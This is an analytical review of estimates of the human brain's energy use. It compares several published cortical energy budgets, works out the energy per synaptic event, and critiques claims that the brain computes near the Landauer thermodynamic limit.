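Lennie's average neuron, with 17,500 synapses, a release probability of one half and 4,000 glutamate molecules per vesicle, releases 35 million molecules per spike. At 0.16 spikes per second, a gram of cortex would recycle only 0.02 micromoles of glutamate per minute, compared with 0.17 at 1.2 spikes per second. Yu and colleagues found that a rate of about 1.2 per second fits the human data. "Signaling rate" is a safer term for this than "firing rate" because the scanner measures transmitter, not spikes. If synapses release glutamate half as often per spike as assumed, neurons must fire twice as often to recycle the same amount.

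The method relies on a mathematical model to separate glutamate's role as a transmitter from its role in ordinary metabolism. *Modeling the glutamate–glutamine neurotransmitter cycle* acknowledges that the standard model, with one compartment for neurons and one for astrocytes, has been controversial. Unlabeled glutamine also dilutes the signal, and the calculated rate depends on how researchers correct for this. Still, the method would have to be wrong by about sevenfold for Lennie's figure to be right. One of Lennie's three sources for glucose use, by Shen and colleagues, was a carbon-13 study of the glutamate cycle, but Lennie used it only for glucose.

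Most of the gap between 0.16 and 1.2 spikes per second comes from how much energy each budget allots to signaling. Yu and colleagues assign about 70% of the cortex's energy to signaling and 30% to resting potentials and upkeep. Lennie assigns 13% to spikes and the currents they cause. Raising that share to 70%, while keeping Lennie's figure of 2.4 billion ATP per spike, would give a rate of 0.87 spikes per second. Also using the mammalian value for wasted sodium would raise it to about 1.2. The exact match is partly luck, but it suggests that the two budgets could differ this much without assuming very different neurons.

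Jamadar and colleagues give the same overall split for gray matter in their review, with 49% of the total going to synapses and 9% to spikes. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) infers that synapses use most of the energy, often close to 90%, from the way energy use follows synapse density as the cortex develops. That is probably too high for signaling alone, because the estimate would also include energy used by anything else that grows in step with synapses, such as membrane that has to be kept at its resting voltage.

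The higher firing rate seems more credible. A measurement of neurotransmitter gives it some support, and the 2018 budget that uses it assigns 30% of energy to resting potentials and upkeep, which is within the 20% to 40% that fits the changes seen in sleep and anesthesia. The budget and the comparison of brain states aren't fully independent, because Hyder worked on both. The higher rate considerably weakens Lennie's conclusion about how few neurons can signal strongly at once. At 1.2 spikes per second, the limit is 1 neuron in 42 instead of 1 in 312.

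Treating the cortex as uniform weakens all these calculations. *A 3D atlas of functional human brain energetic connectome* (Yu, Akif and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single average with a map of energy use. It combines the energy used by each process with cell densities from stained human tissue and synapse densities from PET scans of living people, so it depends less on rodent anatomy.

### 0.1 watts for computation

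Levy and Calvert divided the energy by purpose instead of by cell process. In their audit, the brain's 17 W of glucose yields 6.2 W of ATP power, with most of the rest lost as heat. Cortical gray matter gets 3.09 W of this ATP power, the white matter beneath it gets 1.85 W, and the rest of the brain gets 1.25 W.

The claim that the cortex runs on much less than 20 W is based on this figure of 3 W for gray matter. The figure is consistent with Lennie's budget. Lennie's 3.4 × 10^21 ATP per minute is about 3 billion ATP per neuron per second, and the audit's 3.09 W converts to about the same rate at the energy per ATP that the audit implies.

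The audit then divides the cortex's power use between computation and communication. In a commentary excerpted in Vocal's *brain power*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian explains that communication moves information from one place to another without changing it, as the optic nerve does. Computation turns an input into a different output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as estimating or predicting a hidden quantity from its input and expressing the answer in the time between its spikes.

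Computation here means the ATP used to pump ions after the excitatory currents a neuron receives between spikes. Communication means the ATP used for spikes, the resting potentials of axons, and the release and recycling of vesicles. Computation uses 0.1 W and communication uses 3.5 W, 35 times as much. If all of the white matter's 1.85 W counts as communication, gray matter uses the remaining 1.65 W or so of communication power.

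The ratio was just over 20 in the April 2020 preprint. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* later halved the figure for computation. This reduction came from a change in the modeling, since nobody had remeasured the brain in the meantime.

The 0.1 W is also low for what it covers. Synaptic currents are the largest item in most recent budgets. If synapses use 49% of gray matter's energy, as in the breakdown by Jamadar and colleagues, they use 1.5 W of the audit's 3.09 W. Even in Lennie's budget, where neurons fire only once every six seconds, these currents use about 0.2 W.

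The discrepancy also appears at single synapses. Levy and Calvert predict that it takes 2,000 to 2,500 synaptic transmissions to fire a neuron. The audit's 0.1 W provides each cortical neuron with about 100 million ATP per second. At the rat budget's 137,000 ATP per vesicle for currents in the receiving cell, 2,500 transmissions would use 340 million ATP, so the neuron could fire about 0.3 times per second. For it to fire once per second, each transmission could use only 40,000 ATP, less than a third of the rat value. This is possible, since measurements in the cortex vary more than tenfold, but it means that the 0.1 W depends on assumptions about synapses as well as on a definition.

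### Other places to draw the line

Levy himself has drawn the line between computation and communication differently in another paper. *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit* (Levy, Berger and Fleidervish, 2014) examines a single neuron. The initial segment, the stretch of axon next to the cell body, determines whether the neuron fires, and sodium channels there open once the voltage is high enough. The paper defines computation as adding up the activated channels in the initial segment, and communication as getting the signal there from the synapses. Communication accounted for 99.998% of the energy.

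So the currents that make up nearly all of the communication under the 2014 definition are what the 2021 definition calls computation. The 2014 definition would count only about 2 millionths of a watt of the audit's 0.1 W as computation.

The 2014 paper also describes an older and broader definition of computation, which goes back to the model neuron of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. In that model, a neuron computes by combining its inputs, producing a pulse when they reach a threshold, and resetting its voltage. This definition is reasonable because the threshold turns a continuous voltage into a yes-or-no output, and Levy and Calvert themselves define computation as a transformation of input into output. One could still call the spike's journey down the axon communication, but then the energy of a single spike has to be divided between computation and communication.

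Synaptic transmission is just as hard to classify. A synapse is less likely to release a vesicle of neurotransmitter when spikes come quickly, so what the next neuron receives depends on recent activity as well as the latest spike. The strength of the synapse also determines how much each input affects that neuron. If these effects are part of the computation, then the energy used to release and recycle vesicles counts as energy used for computation.

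Balasubramanian's commentary does not consistently separate communication from computation. Balasubramanian writes that the 2001 rat budget already implied that communication dominates, because spikes and their effects on receiving neurons used most of the energy. But those effects are largely the excitatory currents that Levy and Calvert count as computation. They accounted for 34% of signaling energy in the rat budget and 50% in the revised one.

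With the audit's totals and the shares given by Jamadar and colleagues, different definitions give the following amounts for the same cortex:

| What counts as computation | Power |
|---|---|
| Adding up activated channels at the initial segment (2014 definition) | about 0.000002 W |
| Excitatory currents in receiving neurons (2021 audit) | 0.1 W |
| All synaptic activity in gray matter | about 1.5 W |
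| Synaptic activity and spikes in gray matter | about 1.8 W |
| Everything gray matter does | 3.1 W |

The arithmetic behind these figures is correct, although it is uncertain how much energy synaptic currents use. But 0.1 W can't be the power a cortex would need if communication used no energy, because it covers currents that arise only when other neurons send spikes. Tonielli and colleagues avoid the problem in their simulated network by dividing energy among baseline activity, synaptic maintenance, spikes and transmission.

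White matter is the clearest case of communication, and it takes 37% of the cortex's ATP power in the audit, or 1.85 W. By the shares that Jamadar and colleagues give, signaling accounts for only 18% of white matter's energy use, or about 0.3 W. The rest keeps the axons and the cells around them alive and ready to signal. It is fair to conclude that long-distance connections use a lot of energy, but the 35-fold ratio depends too much on what counts as communication to support much else.

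### The energy used for learning

According to Balasubramanian, the audit assigns 27% of the cortex's power, or about 1.3 W, to its third heading, making synapses. This consists of assembling filaments of actin (a protein in the cell's skeleton), building new membrane, and moving materials to where the cell needs them. Balasubramanian concludes that more than a quarter of the brain's energy use supports ongoing learning.

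The audit probably overstates the energy used for synapse growth. Its figures for computation, communication and synapse growth add up to 4.9 W, which is its total ATP power for cortical gray and white matter. This leaves nothing for ordinary upkeep, so that energy must already be counted in one of the three categories. Much of it is likely to be counted as growth, because cells also assemble actin and replace membrane as part of upkeep.

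Karbowski (2019), in *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory*, arrived at a much smaller figure by counting reactions in a dendritic spine, the small bump on a dendrite that holds the receiving side of an excitatory synapse. Using data from rats, he estimated the ATP that each process involved in changing a synapse's strength takes:

| Process | ATP per spine per minute |
|---|---|
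| Phosphorylating proteins | 310,000–910,000 |
| Renewing actin filaments | 8,100 |
| Pumping out calcium | 6,000 |
| Replacing proteins | 3,700 |
| Recycling glutamate that triggers the change | 1,600 |
| Releasing ATP from astrocytes as a signal | 60 |

Fast excitatory transmission at the same synapse takes 8.4 million ATP per minute, assuming one vesicle per second. Plasticity, which changes the synapse's strength, therefore takes 4% to 11% as much energy.

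Nearly all of that is phosphorylation, in which an enzyme activates a protein by attaching a phosphate group from ATP. Karbowski assumed that a spine has 10,000 proteins at the synapse and that calcium strongly activates a tenth of them. Each of those goes through 300 cycles per minute at between one and three sites, and each cycle takes one ATP:

10,000 × 0.1 × 300 × 1 = 300,000 ATP per minute

The remaining proteins add about 7,000. The rate of 300 is the weak point, because it comes from a single enzyme, CaMKII, and there are hardly any data on the others. If every protein were fully active, phosphorylation would use 15 million ATP per minute, nearly twice as much as fast transmission. Karbowski offers this as an upper limit on the possible error, not as a realistic case.

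The 27% and Karbowski's 4% to 11% measure different things. The 27% is a share of all the ATP power in the human cortex, including white matter. Karbowski's range is the energy used by plasticity relative to that used by fast excitatory transmission in the rat. If synapses use 49% of gray matter's energy, all of it for fast excitatory transmission, that range is equivalent to about 2% to 5% of gray matter's total.

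The two estimates also count different reactions. Levy and Calvert include building and transporting material throughout the cell, while Karbowski counts chemistry inside an existing spine. This matters for processes such as rebuilding actin. In Karbowski's spine, actin uses 0.1% as much energy as fast transmission, but rebuilding actin accounted for a quarter of oxygen use in slices of juvenile rat brain. Most of the difference could come from actin elsewhere in the cells and from the youth of the tissue. Neither figure measures how much energy goes into learning a particular thing.

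Experiments on animals suggest that forming memories can take a lot of energy. *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity* describes a 2005 experiment in which Mery and Kawecki trained fruit flies in spaced sessions so that they formed long-term memories, then took away their food. The trained flies died about 20% sooner than the controls. In other work, flies doubled their sugar intake while forming a long-term memory. These results are for whole animals, which may have changed in other ways after training, so they don't show what share of the brain's power goes to forming memories.

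Karbowski also modeled how much extra energy a synapse uses to store a new memory, beyond what it already uses to preserve old ones. For most of the settings he tried, the extra energy was small, and longer-lasting memories took proportionally more. Keeping a synapse able to learn may use far more energy than learning one more thing, much as keeping a brain running uses far more than concentrating adds.

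The shares in the three human budgets can't be compared directly item by item, because Lennie covers only gray matter, Levy and Calvert include white matter, and only Yu and colleagues report the two tissues separately. The firing rate for Levy and Calvert is calculated from their 0.1 W, using the rat value for ATP per vesicle.

| Budget | Human inputs | Borrowed from rodents | Signals per neuron per second | Shares of ATP use |
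|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lennie | 475 g of gray matter; 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute; 17,500 synapses per neuron | ATP per vesicle and per area of membrane; thickness of axons and dendrites | 0.16, from leftover energy | Upkeep 50%, resting potentials 38%, spikes and synaptic currents 13% |
| Yu and colleagues (2018) | PET and carbon-13 measurements; human anatomy where available | Much of the cell biophysics | 1.2, from the fit with carbon-13 data | Gray matter: signaling 70%, resting potentials and upkeep 30% |
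| Levy and Calvert | 17 W of glucose; 3.09 W of ATP power in gray matter and 1.85 W in white | Cell-level values, largely | about 0.3, if a vesicle takes as much ATP as in rats | Communication 71%, synapse growth 27%, computation 2% |

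## From whole-brain power to energy per synaptic event

Engineers who compare brains with chips usually want the energy of a single operation, and for the brain they usually choose the arrival of one spike at one synapse. The top-down estimate divides the brain's power by the number of arrivals per second. A spike normally reaches every synapse on the neuron's axon, so the division is:

energy per synaptic event = power ÷ (number of synapses × mean firing rate)

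*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired hardware, uses a power of 20 W, a firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second, and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. With 10^14 synapses, the brain handles 7 × 10^13 synaptic events per second at 286 femtojoules (fJ) each. With 10^15, it handles ten times as many at 29 fJ each. Other published figures are 10 fJ and 1 fJ. Most of this spread comes from the number of events, not from the power.

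### Counting neurons and synapses

The number of neurons is fairly certain, at about 86 billion. Researchers estimate it by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei that belong to neurons, and counting them in small samples. Many papers round the total to 100 billion, which is only 16% too high. Anyone who knows the total number of synapses can leave the number of neurons out of the formula.

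Synapses are much harder to count, since a cubic millimeter of human cortex holds about 300 million of them. Researchers cut a small sample into slices thinner than a synapse, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and count the synapses. A large synapse appears in more slices than a small one, so researchers correct for size, and also for any tissue shrinkage during preparation. They then multiply the resulting density by the volume of the cortex to get the total.

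In *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains*, Karbowski lists 290 billion synapses per cubic centimeter in the adult human temporal cortex, 310 billion in the visual cortex and 340 billion in the frontal cortex. At the average of these densities, Lennie's 475 g of gray matter contains 1.4 × 10^14 synapses, and Herculano-Houzel's 633 g contains 1.9 × 10^14. Lennie's own budget includes 3.3 × 10^14 synapses because Lennie used more than twice the measured density for the human cortex.

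The figure of 10^15 synapses seems to come from a rule of thumb. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (Markovic, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2020) gives 10^11 neurons with an average of 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10^15. But about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells, which receive only a few inputs each. Applying 10,000 synapses per neuron to the 16.3 billion neurons of the cortex gives 1.6 × 10^14, in line with the counts from tissue. Synapses elsewhere raise the total, but probably not to 10^15, so the lower part of the usual range is better supported.

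### How often neurons fire

The average firing rate is hard to estimate because a few neurons produce most of the spikes. *The log-dynamic brain* (Buzsáki and Mizuseki, 2014) reviewed recordings from rats, monkeys and human patients. The average rates of individual neurons in the cortex spanned at least four orders of magnitude. The logarithms of the rates roughly followed a bell curve, so many neurons fire very slowly and a small fraction fire very fast.

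Buzsáki and Mizuseki argue that a single mean can't describe such skewed firing rates, but the ordinary mean is the right number for calculating energy per event, because the formula depends on the total number of spikes. Suppose nine neurons fire 0.1 times per second and one fires 10 times. The median is 0.1, but the mean is 1.1. Using the median would overstate the energy per event about elevenfold.

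The measured mean firing rate depends heavily on which neurons experimenters record. For decades, they pushed a metal electrode slowly through the cortex until they found a neuron that was firing vigorously. Short recordings also miss neurons that fire only once every few minutes, and some researchers drop the slowest-firing ones from their analysis. All of this makes the measured mean too high and the estimated energy per event too low.

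Newer silicon probes don't require this search, but they still miss silent neurons. Levenstein and Okun (2022), in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, cite an anatomical estimate that these probes should detect about twice as many neurons as they do. The probes also pick up background spikes that software can't assign to particular cells. There are typically 20% to 50% as many of these as there are assigned spikes. If they come from the missing half of the neurons, the true mean firing rate is 60% to 75% of the recorded one.

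The least biased recordings come from a glass pipette that touches one cell at a time. In the part of the mouse cortex that handles the whiskers, 14 of 106 neurons fired less than once in 100 seconds. Levenstein and Okun fitted a curve to the others, which implies a mean of 8.5 spikes per second and a median of about 3. With those 14 neurons included, the mean is about 7, ten times the rate that Olin-Ammentorp uses. The slower half of the neurons produced 4% of the spikes.

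A mouse's whisker cortex may well be more active than the average part of a human brain, but nobody has an unbiased sample of human neurons to compare it with. One of the human data sets in Buzsáki and Mizuseki's review covers 236 neurons in a single fold of the temporal lobe, recorded during sleep. The formula also assumes that fast-firing and slow-firing neurons have the same number of output synapses, which is probably not quite true.

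According to Karbowski, the probability that an arriving spike releases transmitter could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.7, and it varies over time and between inputs. Dividing the energy per arrival by this probability gives the energy per release. At 0.25, the value in the 2001 rat budget, a release takes four times as much energy as an arrival. Papers that report a figure "per synaptic event" don't always specify whether the event is an arrival or a release.

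### Where 1 fJ and 10 fJ come from

The lowest figure, 1 fJ per synaptic event, comes from a press release about the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen, which Zimmer (2006) quotes in *You're a Dim Bulb*. According to the press release, the brain performs 10^16 synaptic events per second on 10 W. Zimmer asked Bill Leonard, an expert on human brain evolution, whether this was true, and Leonard replied that 10 W was a bit low because an average brain uses about 15 W. Zimmer concluded that the claim had held up, but Leonard had checked only the power and not the number of synaptic events.

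The number of events is much more doubtful. A total of 10^16 per second would require 10^15 synapses that each receive 10 spikes per second, or 2 × 10^14 synapses that each receive 50. Ten spikes per second is higher than the mouse estimate, and 50 is far above any average that the recordings support.

The physicist Karlheinz Meier's figure is 10 fJ. As *Energetics of the brain and AI* reports it, the calculation has two halves:

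- 10^11 neurons × 1 spike per second × 10^-10 J per spike = 10 W
- 10^15 synapses × 1 event per second × 10^-14 J per event = 10 W

The sum is exactly 20 W, so Meier may have chosen the energy per event to fit the total. *Energetics of the brain and AI* derives the energy per event separately from ATP use, using a billion molecules per spike and 100,000 per synaptic transmission, at 10^-19 J per molecule. The energy per molecule is close to the rat-brain value. The ATP counts are reasonable as rough estimates, since the budgets give 119 to 920 million molecules per spike and 164,000 per vesicle released.

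But numbers rounded to the nearest power of ten can't confirm a total to within a factor of two. With 86 billion neurons and 2 × 10^14 synapses, the same unit energies add up to only 10.6 W. The calculation also compares power from ATP with the 20 W the brain gets from burning glucose, of which it captures only about 10 to 13 W in ATP. Meier's two items would use more than all of that ATP power, leaving nothing for resting potentials or upkeep. The match with 20 W therefore isn't evidence for the unit energies, whether or not Meier fitted them.

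The same 10 fJ also serves as a benchmark for hardware. In *A Power Efficient Artificial Neuron Using Superconducting Nanowires*, Toomey, Segall and Berggren (2019) list it as the human brain's energy per switching event, next to figures for three artificial systems, and cite a 2016 review by the computer engineer Steve Furber. They acknowledge that the figure for their own device is a projection, and describe the others as measurements on large systems. The brain's figure can't be a measurement, because nobody has measured the energy of one synaptic event in a human brain.

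### Which inputs matter most

The table starts from 16 W of fuel power, 2 × 10^14 synapses and 1 spike per second, which gives 80 fJ per arriving spike. Each row changes one choice, except the row for cortical gray matter, which changes both power and synapse count. That row bases its power on the energy in the glucose the tissue takes up, with Karbowski's rates for adults at the low end and Lennie's at the high end.

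| Changed input | Values | Energy per event | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel power | 14–20 W | 70–100 fJ | 1.4 |
| ATP power instead of fuel power | 8–11 W | 40–55 fJ | 1.4 |
| Cortical gray matter only | 5.8–8.9 W, 1.41 × 10^14 synapses | 41–63 fJ | 1.5 |
| Number of synapses | 10^14–10^15 | 16–160 fJ | 10 |
| Mean firing rate | 0.16–7 per second | 11–500 fJ | 44 |
| Releases instead of arrivals | Probability 0.05–0.7 | 114–1,600 fJ | 14 |

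The brain's power, which researchers have measured more carefully than any other input, contributes the least uncertainty to the result, and knowing it exactly would hardly narrow the range of results. The firing rate has the widest range, but only because of Lennie's very low estimate of 0.16 spikes per second. Between 0.7 and 7 spikes per second, the result changes tenfold, as much as it does across the range for the number of synapses and somewhat less than across the range for the probability of release.

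The errors multiply when several choices change together. With 7 W of ATP power, 10^15 synapses and 7 spikes per second, each spike arrival at a synapse takes 1 fJ, the same as Boahen's figure. With 20 W of fuel power, 10^14 synapses and 0.16 spikes per second, it takes 1,250 fJ. If the probability of release is 0.05, that becomes 25,000 fJ per release.

A much narrower range, about 20 to 230 fJ, is defensible for fuel power per arriving spike. The whole-brain measurements support 14 to 17 W, and the tissue counts and Lennie's estimate suggest 1.5 to 3.3 × 10^14 synapses. The firing rate used here, 0.5 to 2 spikes per second, includes Olin-Ammentorp's 0.7 and the 1.2 that fits the carbon-13 measurements of neurotransmitter recycling, but this range is a judgment and the true average could lie outside it.

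### The energy of one more event

All of these figures are averages that include the power used to keep silent neurons at their resting voltage and to replace worn-out proteins. Estimating the energy used by one more event requires an energy budget that breaks the total down by process.

In the 2001 rat budget, each released vesicle takes 164,000 ATP molecules. At the rat-brain value of 58.9 kJ per mole, that is 16 fJ. The cell has to burn about 25 fJ of glucose to make that much ATP, if each glucose molecule yields 31 ATP.

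Markovic and colleagues estimate that a synaptic event uses 160,000 ATP molecules, or 26 fJ, and a spike uses 380 million, or 60 pJ. Their ATP counts match the 2001 budget, but their conversion to joules implies 98 kJ per mole of ATP, far more than any published value for living tissue. The 26 fJ figure therefore overstates the energy in the ATP, though it happens to be close to the energy in the glucose used to make it.

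Averaged over all spikes that arrive at a synapse, including those that fail to trigger a release, the energy per spike is a quarter of the energy per release. An extra spike also takes energy to travel along the axon. In the revised budget this is 119 million ATP, divided among the neuron's 8,000 output synapses. The last row of the table is the average for the rat cortex, calculated from its measured ATP use and the same rate of 4 spikes per second.

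| What the figure covers, in the rat cortex | ATP | Energy in the ATP | Energy in the glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vesicle released | 164,000 | 16 fJ | 25 fJ |
| One arriving spike, at a release probability of 0.25 | 41,000 | 4 fJ | 6 fJ |
| One arriving spike, with its share of the axon's energy | 56,000 | 5.5 fJ | 8 fJ |
| All energy use, divided by arriving spikes | 112,000–170,000 | 11–17 fJ | 17–26 fJ |

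The average energy per synaptic event is two to three times the energy each additional event uses in the same tissue. Measurements during sleep and anesthesia suggest a smaller difference. If 20% to 40% of the brain's power is fixed, each additional event should use 60% to 80% of the average, rather than the third to a half found here. The revised budget may therefore leave out some of the energy that rises with activity, which would be consistent with its low total.

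The averages are 41 to 63 fJ for the human cortex and 17 to 26 fJ for the rat's, but the human figure assumes 1 spike per second and the rat figure assumes 4. At 4 spikes per second, the human average would be 10 to 16 fJ, lower than the rat's. The apparent difference between the species depends entirely on a firing rate that is not well known.

### Rats, cats and primates

Comparing species directly would show whether energy estimates from rats apply to people. Karbowski divided glucose use by synapse density in rats, cats, monkeys and humans at various ages. In human and monkey cortex, a synapse uses about 7,000 glucose molecules per second, enough to make 220,000 ATP. The energy in that glucose is 33 fJ per second, or 33 fJ per event if one spike arrives each second. In the visual cortex of rats and cats, a synapse uses five to six times as much.

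The rat data are inconsistent, however. A synapse in the rat's parietal cortex uses no more glucose than one in primates, but a synapse in its visual cortex appears to use several times as much. Both regions take up nearly the same amount of glucose in adult rats, 0.94 and 0.97 micromoles per gram per minute, so the gap comes from the synapse counts, which are 1,350 billion per cubic centimeter for the parietal cortex and 295 billion for the visual cortex. Two groups made these counts, in 1967 and 1983, and a difference in method could explain much of the gap. If the higher count were right for both regions, the difference between rats and primates would disappear, and only the cat would stand out.

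Even a real difference between species in glucose use per synapse wouldn't show that a synaptic event takes less energy in primates, because glucose use also depends on how often spikes arrive. A human synapse could use less because it is less active. Applying the rat's figure of 164,000 ATP to a human synapse is therefore a guess, and it could be too high or too low.

Karbowski's main conclusion is that the energy per synapse stays roughly constant as an animal grows up. The human visual and temporal cortex are partial exceptions, with values two to three times the baseline between about ages 3 and 15. For the other regions, the evidence for constancy is the lack of a statistically significant trend over time. Each trend has only five to nine data points, so a moderate change could easily have gone unnoticed.

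### Firing rates inferred from energy

Since recordings are scarce and biased, some researchers estimate the firing rate from the brain's energy use. Using such a rate to find the energy per event is circular. Lennie's 0.16 spikes per second, for example, comes from a budget that already assumes 137,000 ATP each time a spike arrives at a synapse (2.4 billion per spike, across 17,500 synapses). Dividing the cortex's total ATP use by the number of arrivals at that rate gives 1.06 million ATP per arrival, or 104 fJ. This is just the assumed 137,000 divided by 13%, the share of energy that the budget leaves for spikes and their effects.

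Karbowski has a subtler version of the problem. His model of glucose use has three parts:

glucose use = resting cost + (spike cost × firing rate) + (synaptic cost × synapse density × firing rate)

Nobody had recorded firing rates in the developing animals, so Karbowski chose the firing rates and values for energy per synaptic event that best fitted the glucose data. The rates averaged about 1 spike per second, ranging from roughly 0.1 in one region of the monkey cortex to 2.3 in the cat. Regions with lower rates used more energy per synaptic event. This energy rose more than twentyfold as the rate fell from 1.3 to 0.1 spikes per second. Karbowski takes this as a sign that synapses adjust their strength to network activity.

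That may be true, but the fit could produce the same pattern by itself. The model multiplies a synaptic energy value by the firing rate, so the energy value must be high when the rate is low to account for the same glucose use. At some ages, the fit also assigns more than 100% of the glucose used in the monkey's sensorimotor cortex to synapses, which Karbowski attributes to systematic errors in the fitting.

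He also used the model to calculate the probability of release and got 0.45 for rat visual cortex and 0.31 for cat visual cortex. He considers this support for the model because both values fall within the experimental range, but that range runs from 0.05 to 0.7, so almost any answer would fit.

In 1989, Ralph Merkle used an energy per operation to estimate the brain's operations per second, rather than the reverse. According to *Energetics of the brain and AI*, he took 5 fJ as the energy a spike needs to pass one node of Ranvier, a gap in the axon's myelin. He divided 10 W by 5 fJ to get 2 × 10^15 operations per second, which he judged to be about the number of synaptic operations. Dividing 10 W by that rate to find the energy per synaptic operation just returns his original 5 fJ, which was a figure for a node of Ranvier and not a measurement of a synapse.

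Measuring how fast the brain recycles the transmitter glutamate could give the energy per vesicle release without a synapse count or a firing rate. If a carbon-13 scan showed that a gram of human cortex recycles 0.17 micromoles of glutamate per minute, about the rate expected if its neurons were like Lennie's average neuron and fired 1.2 spikes per second, that would be 430 billion releases per second at 4,000 molecules per vesicle. The gram takes up 0.26 to 0.40 micromoles of glucose per minute, which supplies 12 to 19 milliwatts, so the average energy use would be 28 to 44 fJ per release. The result would still depend on how much glutamate a human vesicle holds and on the model used to convert the scan into a recycling rate.

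## Energy per bit and the physical minimum

The average synaptic event in the human brain probably uses between 20 and 230 fJ. That is roughly 7 million to 80 million times the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires for erasing a bit, a basic step in computing. Several authors have compared the whole brain with this limit. Their estimates range from exactly the minimum to tens of billions of times as much, depending on what they count as an operation.

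### What it takes to erase a bit

A physical device stores a bit by being in one of two states, such as charged or uncharged. Erasing the bit means putting the device into a fixed state, say uncharged, whatever state it was in before. Two possible states become one, so the device's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall. The surroundings must therefore gain at least as much entropy, and they gain it as heat. Rolf Landauer published the result in 1961:

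least heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. At body temperature, 310 K, the limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 2.97 × 10^-21 J, or 0.0185 electronvolts (eV).

Dividing the brain's power by this energy gives the maximum number of bits the brain could erase per second. That is 5.4 × 10^21 for a brain that releases 16 W and 6.7 × 10^21 for one that releases 20 W. Anders Sandberg gives 1.6 × 10^22 for 20 W in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, but he uses 1.3 × 10^-21 J per bit, which comes from taking the base-10 logarithm instead of the natural logarithm.

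These numbers are ceilings, because the calculation uses only power and temperature. A 16 W electric heater at 37°C has the same ceiling as the brain, even though it computes nothing. The limit also applies only to erasing information, so it sets no minimum energy for an operation that keeps enough information to recover its inputs.

*Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives an upper bound of 6 × 10^20 bits per second, then adopts it as a "working estimate" of the brain's capacity. But a calculation of this kind doesn't show that the brain comes anywhere near the bound.

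### Bits that a neuron passes on

Levy and Calvert report in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* that a neuron's computing is about 10^8 times less efficient than the physical ideal. They measure bits as mutual information, the amount by which a neuron's output reduces uncertainty about its input. If the output narrows eight equally likely inputs to two, it provides two bits. In their model, the output is the time between spikes. Noise lowers the mutual information, however much energy the neuron has used.

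At 10^8 times the Landauer limit, each bit takes 0.3 pJ. The energy audit assigns 0.1 W to computation, or 6 pW per cortical neuron, which is enough for about 20 bits per second. The true rate could be several times higher or lower, since 10^8 is a round number. The 10^8 factor also excludes communication, and including the audit's 3.5 W for communication would raise it to 3.6 × 10^9.

Sandberg uses a different measure, the rate at which a network loses information about its earlier state. Monteforte and Wolf simulated networks of simple model neurons in 2010 and found a loss of about one bit per neuron for each spike. With 10^11 neurons firing once per second, the brain would lose 10^11 bits per second. Erasing bits at that rate takes at least 3 × 10^-10 W, so a 20 W brain uses almost 70 billion times the minimum. Sandberg calls this minimum a very weak bound because it covers only the information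 that the spiking dynamics must lose.

### Operations inferred from heat

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the cortex works at the Landauer limit and performs over 1.2 × 10^21 logical operations per second. They identify an operation with a proton moving inside an ion channel. The number comes from three steps:

1. The cortex has 4.427 W of ATP power.
2. Neurons use 0.358 W of this to maintain their resting potentials, and glia use 0.406 W. That leaves 3.663 W for spikes and the processes that support them.
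3. Dividing 3.663 W by 2.968 × 10^-21 J gives 1.23 × 10^21 operations per second.

The count is the power figure divided by the minimum energy per operation, so it adds no information to the power figure. Because the division assumes that each operation uses the minimum energy, it can't show that the cortex has reached that minimum. The paper's 749 digital reconstructions of neurons don't change the count. They affect the energy per spike, but if each spike uses more energy, the same power supports fewer spikes, and the number of operations per second stays the same.

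Georgiev and colleagues chose proton movements because of a numerical match, without counting the protons. Moving one charge across the 110 millivolts of a spike releases 5.94 times the Landauer limit, and each voltage sensor in an ion channel usually has six positive charges. If a proton hops from one charge to the next, as Kariev and Green have proposed, each hop could release about as much energy as the Landauer limit. But the ratio depends on the voltage, and falls to 5.4 with the 100 millivolts used in the 2001 rat budget.

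A rough count gives far fewer hops than the number of operations the paper claims. In the paper's budget, about 600 million sodium ions enter a neuron during a spike. If each channel opening admits about 6,000 ions, as at the synapses in the rat budget, the spike needs 100,000 openings. Each channel has four sensors with about six charges each, so these openings involve about 2.5 million hops. The paper's figure is 7.8 billion operations per spike, about 3,000 times as many. Including potassium channels and the return of the sensors to rest would narrow the gap only slightly. The paper also counts the passage of one ion through an open channel as six more operations, but by that standard almost any release of heat would count as computing.

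*Upper Limit on the Thermodynamic Information Content of an Action Potential* (Street, 2020) applies the same limit to one spike and gets up to 4.9 × 10^11 bits of Shannon entropy. That is more than 60 times the figure from Georgiev and colleagues. Street's figure corresponds to about 1.5 nanojoules per spike at 310 K, while they use 23 picojoules. Street presents the result as an upper limit and as a reason to doubt the usual assumption that a spike carries at most one bit, but it shows only that thermodynamics allows more than one bit.

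Ma and Guo (2026) make a newer claim of near-perfect efficiency in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*. They simulated small networks of neurons arranged on spheres and found long, repeating patterns of spikes. From these patterns, they estimated that a brain made of such networks could do the equivalent of 6.24 × 10^18 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). They estimated that this would take at least 2.37 W and compared that with 3 W for the brain's computing and communication, which gives an efficiency of 79%.

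The 2.37 W works out to 128 erased bits per floating-point operation, the size of two 64-bit numbers. But neurons don't erase 64-bit numbers, and Ma and Guo acknowledge that their model isn't well suited to floating-point operations. Their other method of conversion gives 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which would lower the efficiency to 22%. They cite Lennie for the 3 W, but Lennie's budget for cortical gray matter assigns half of the energy to upkeep. That leaves about 1.5 W for everything else, less than the supposed minimum of 2.37 W. The most likely source of the error is the estimate of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

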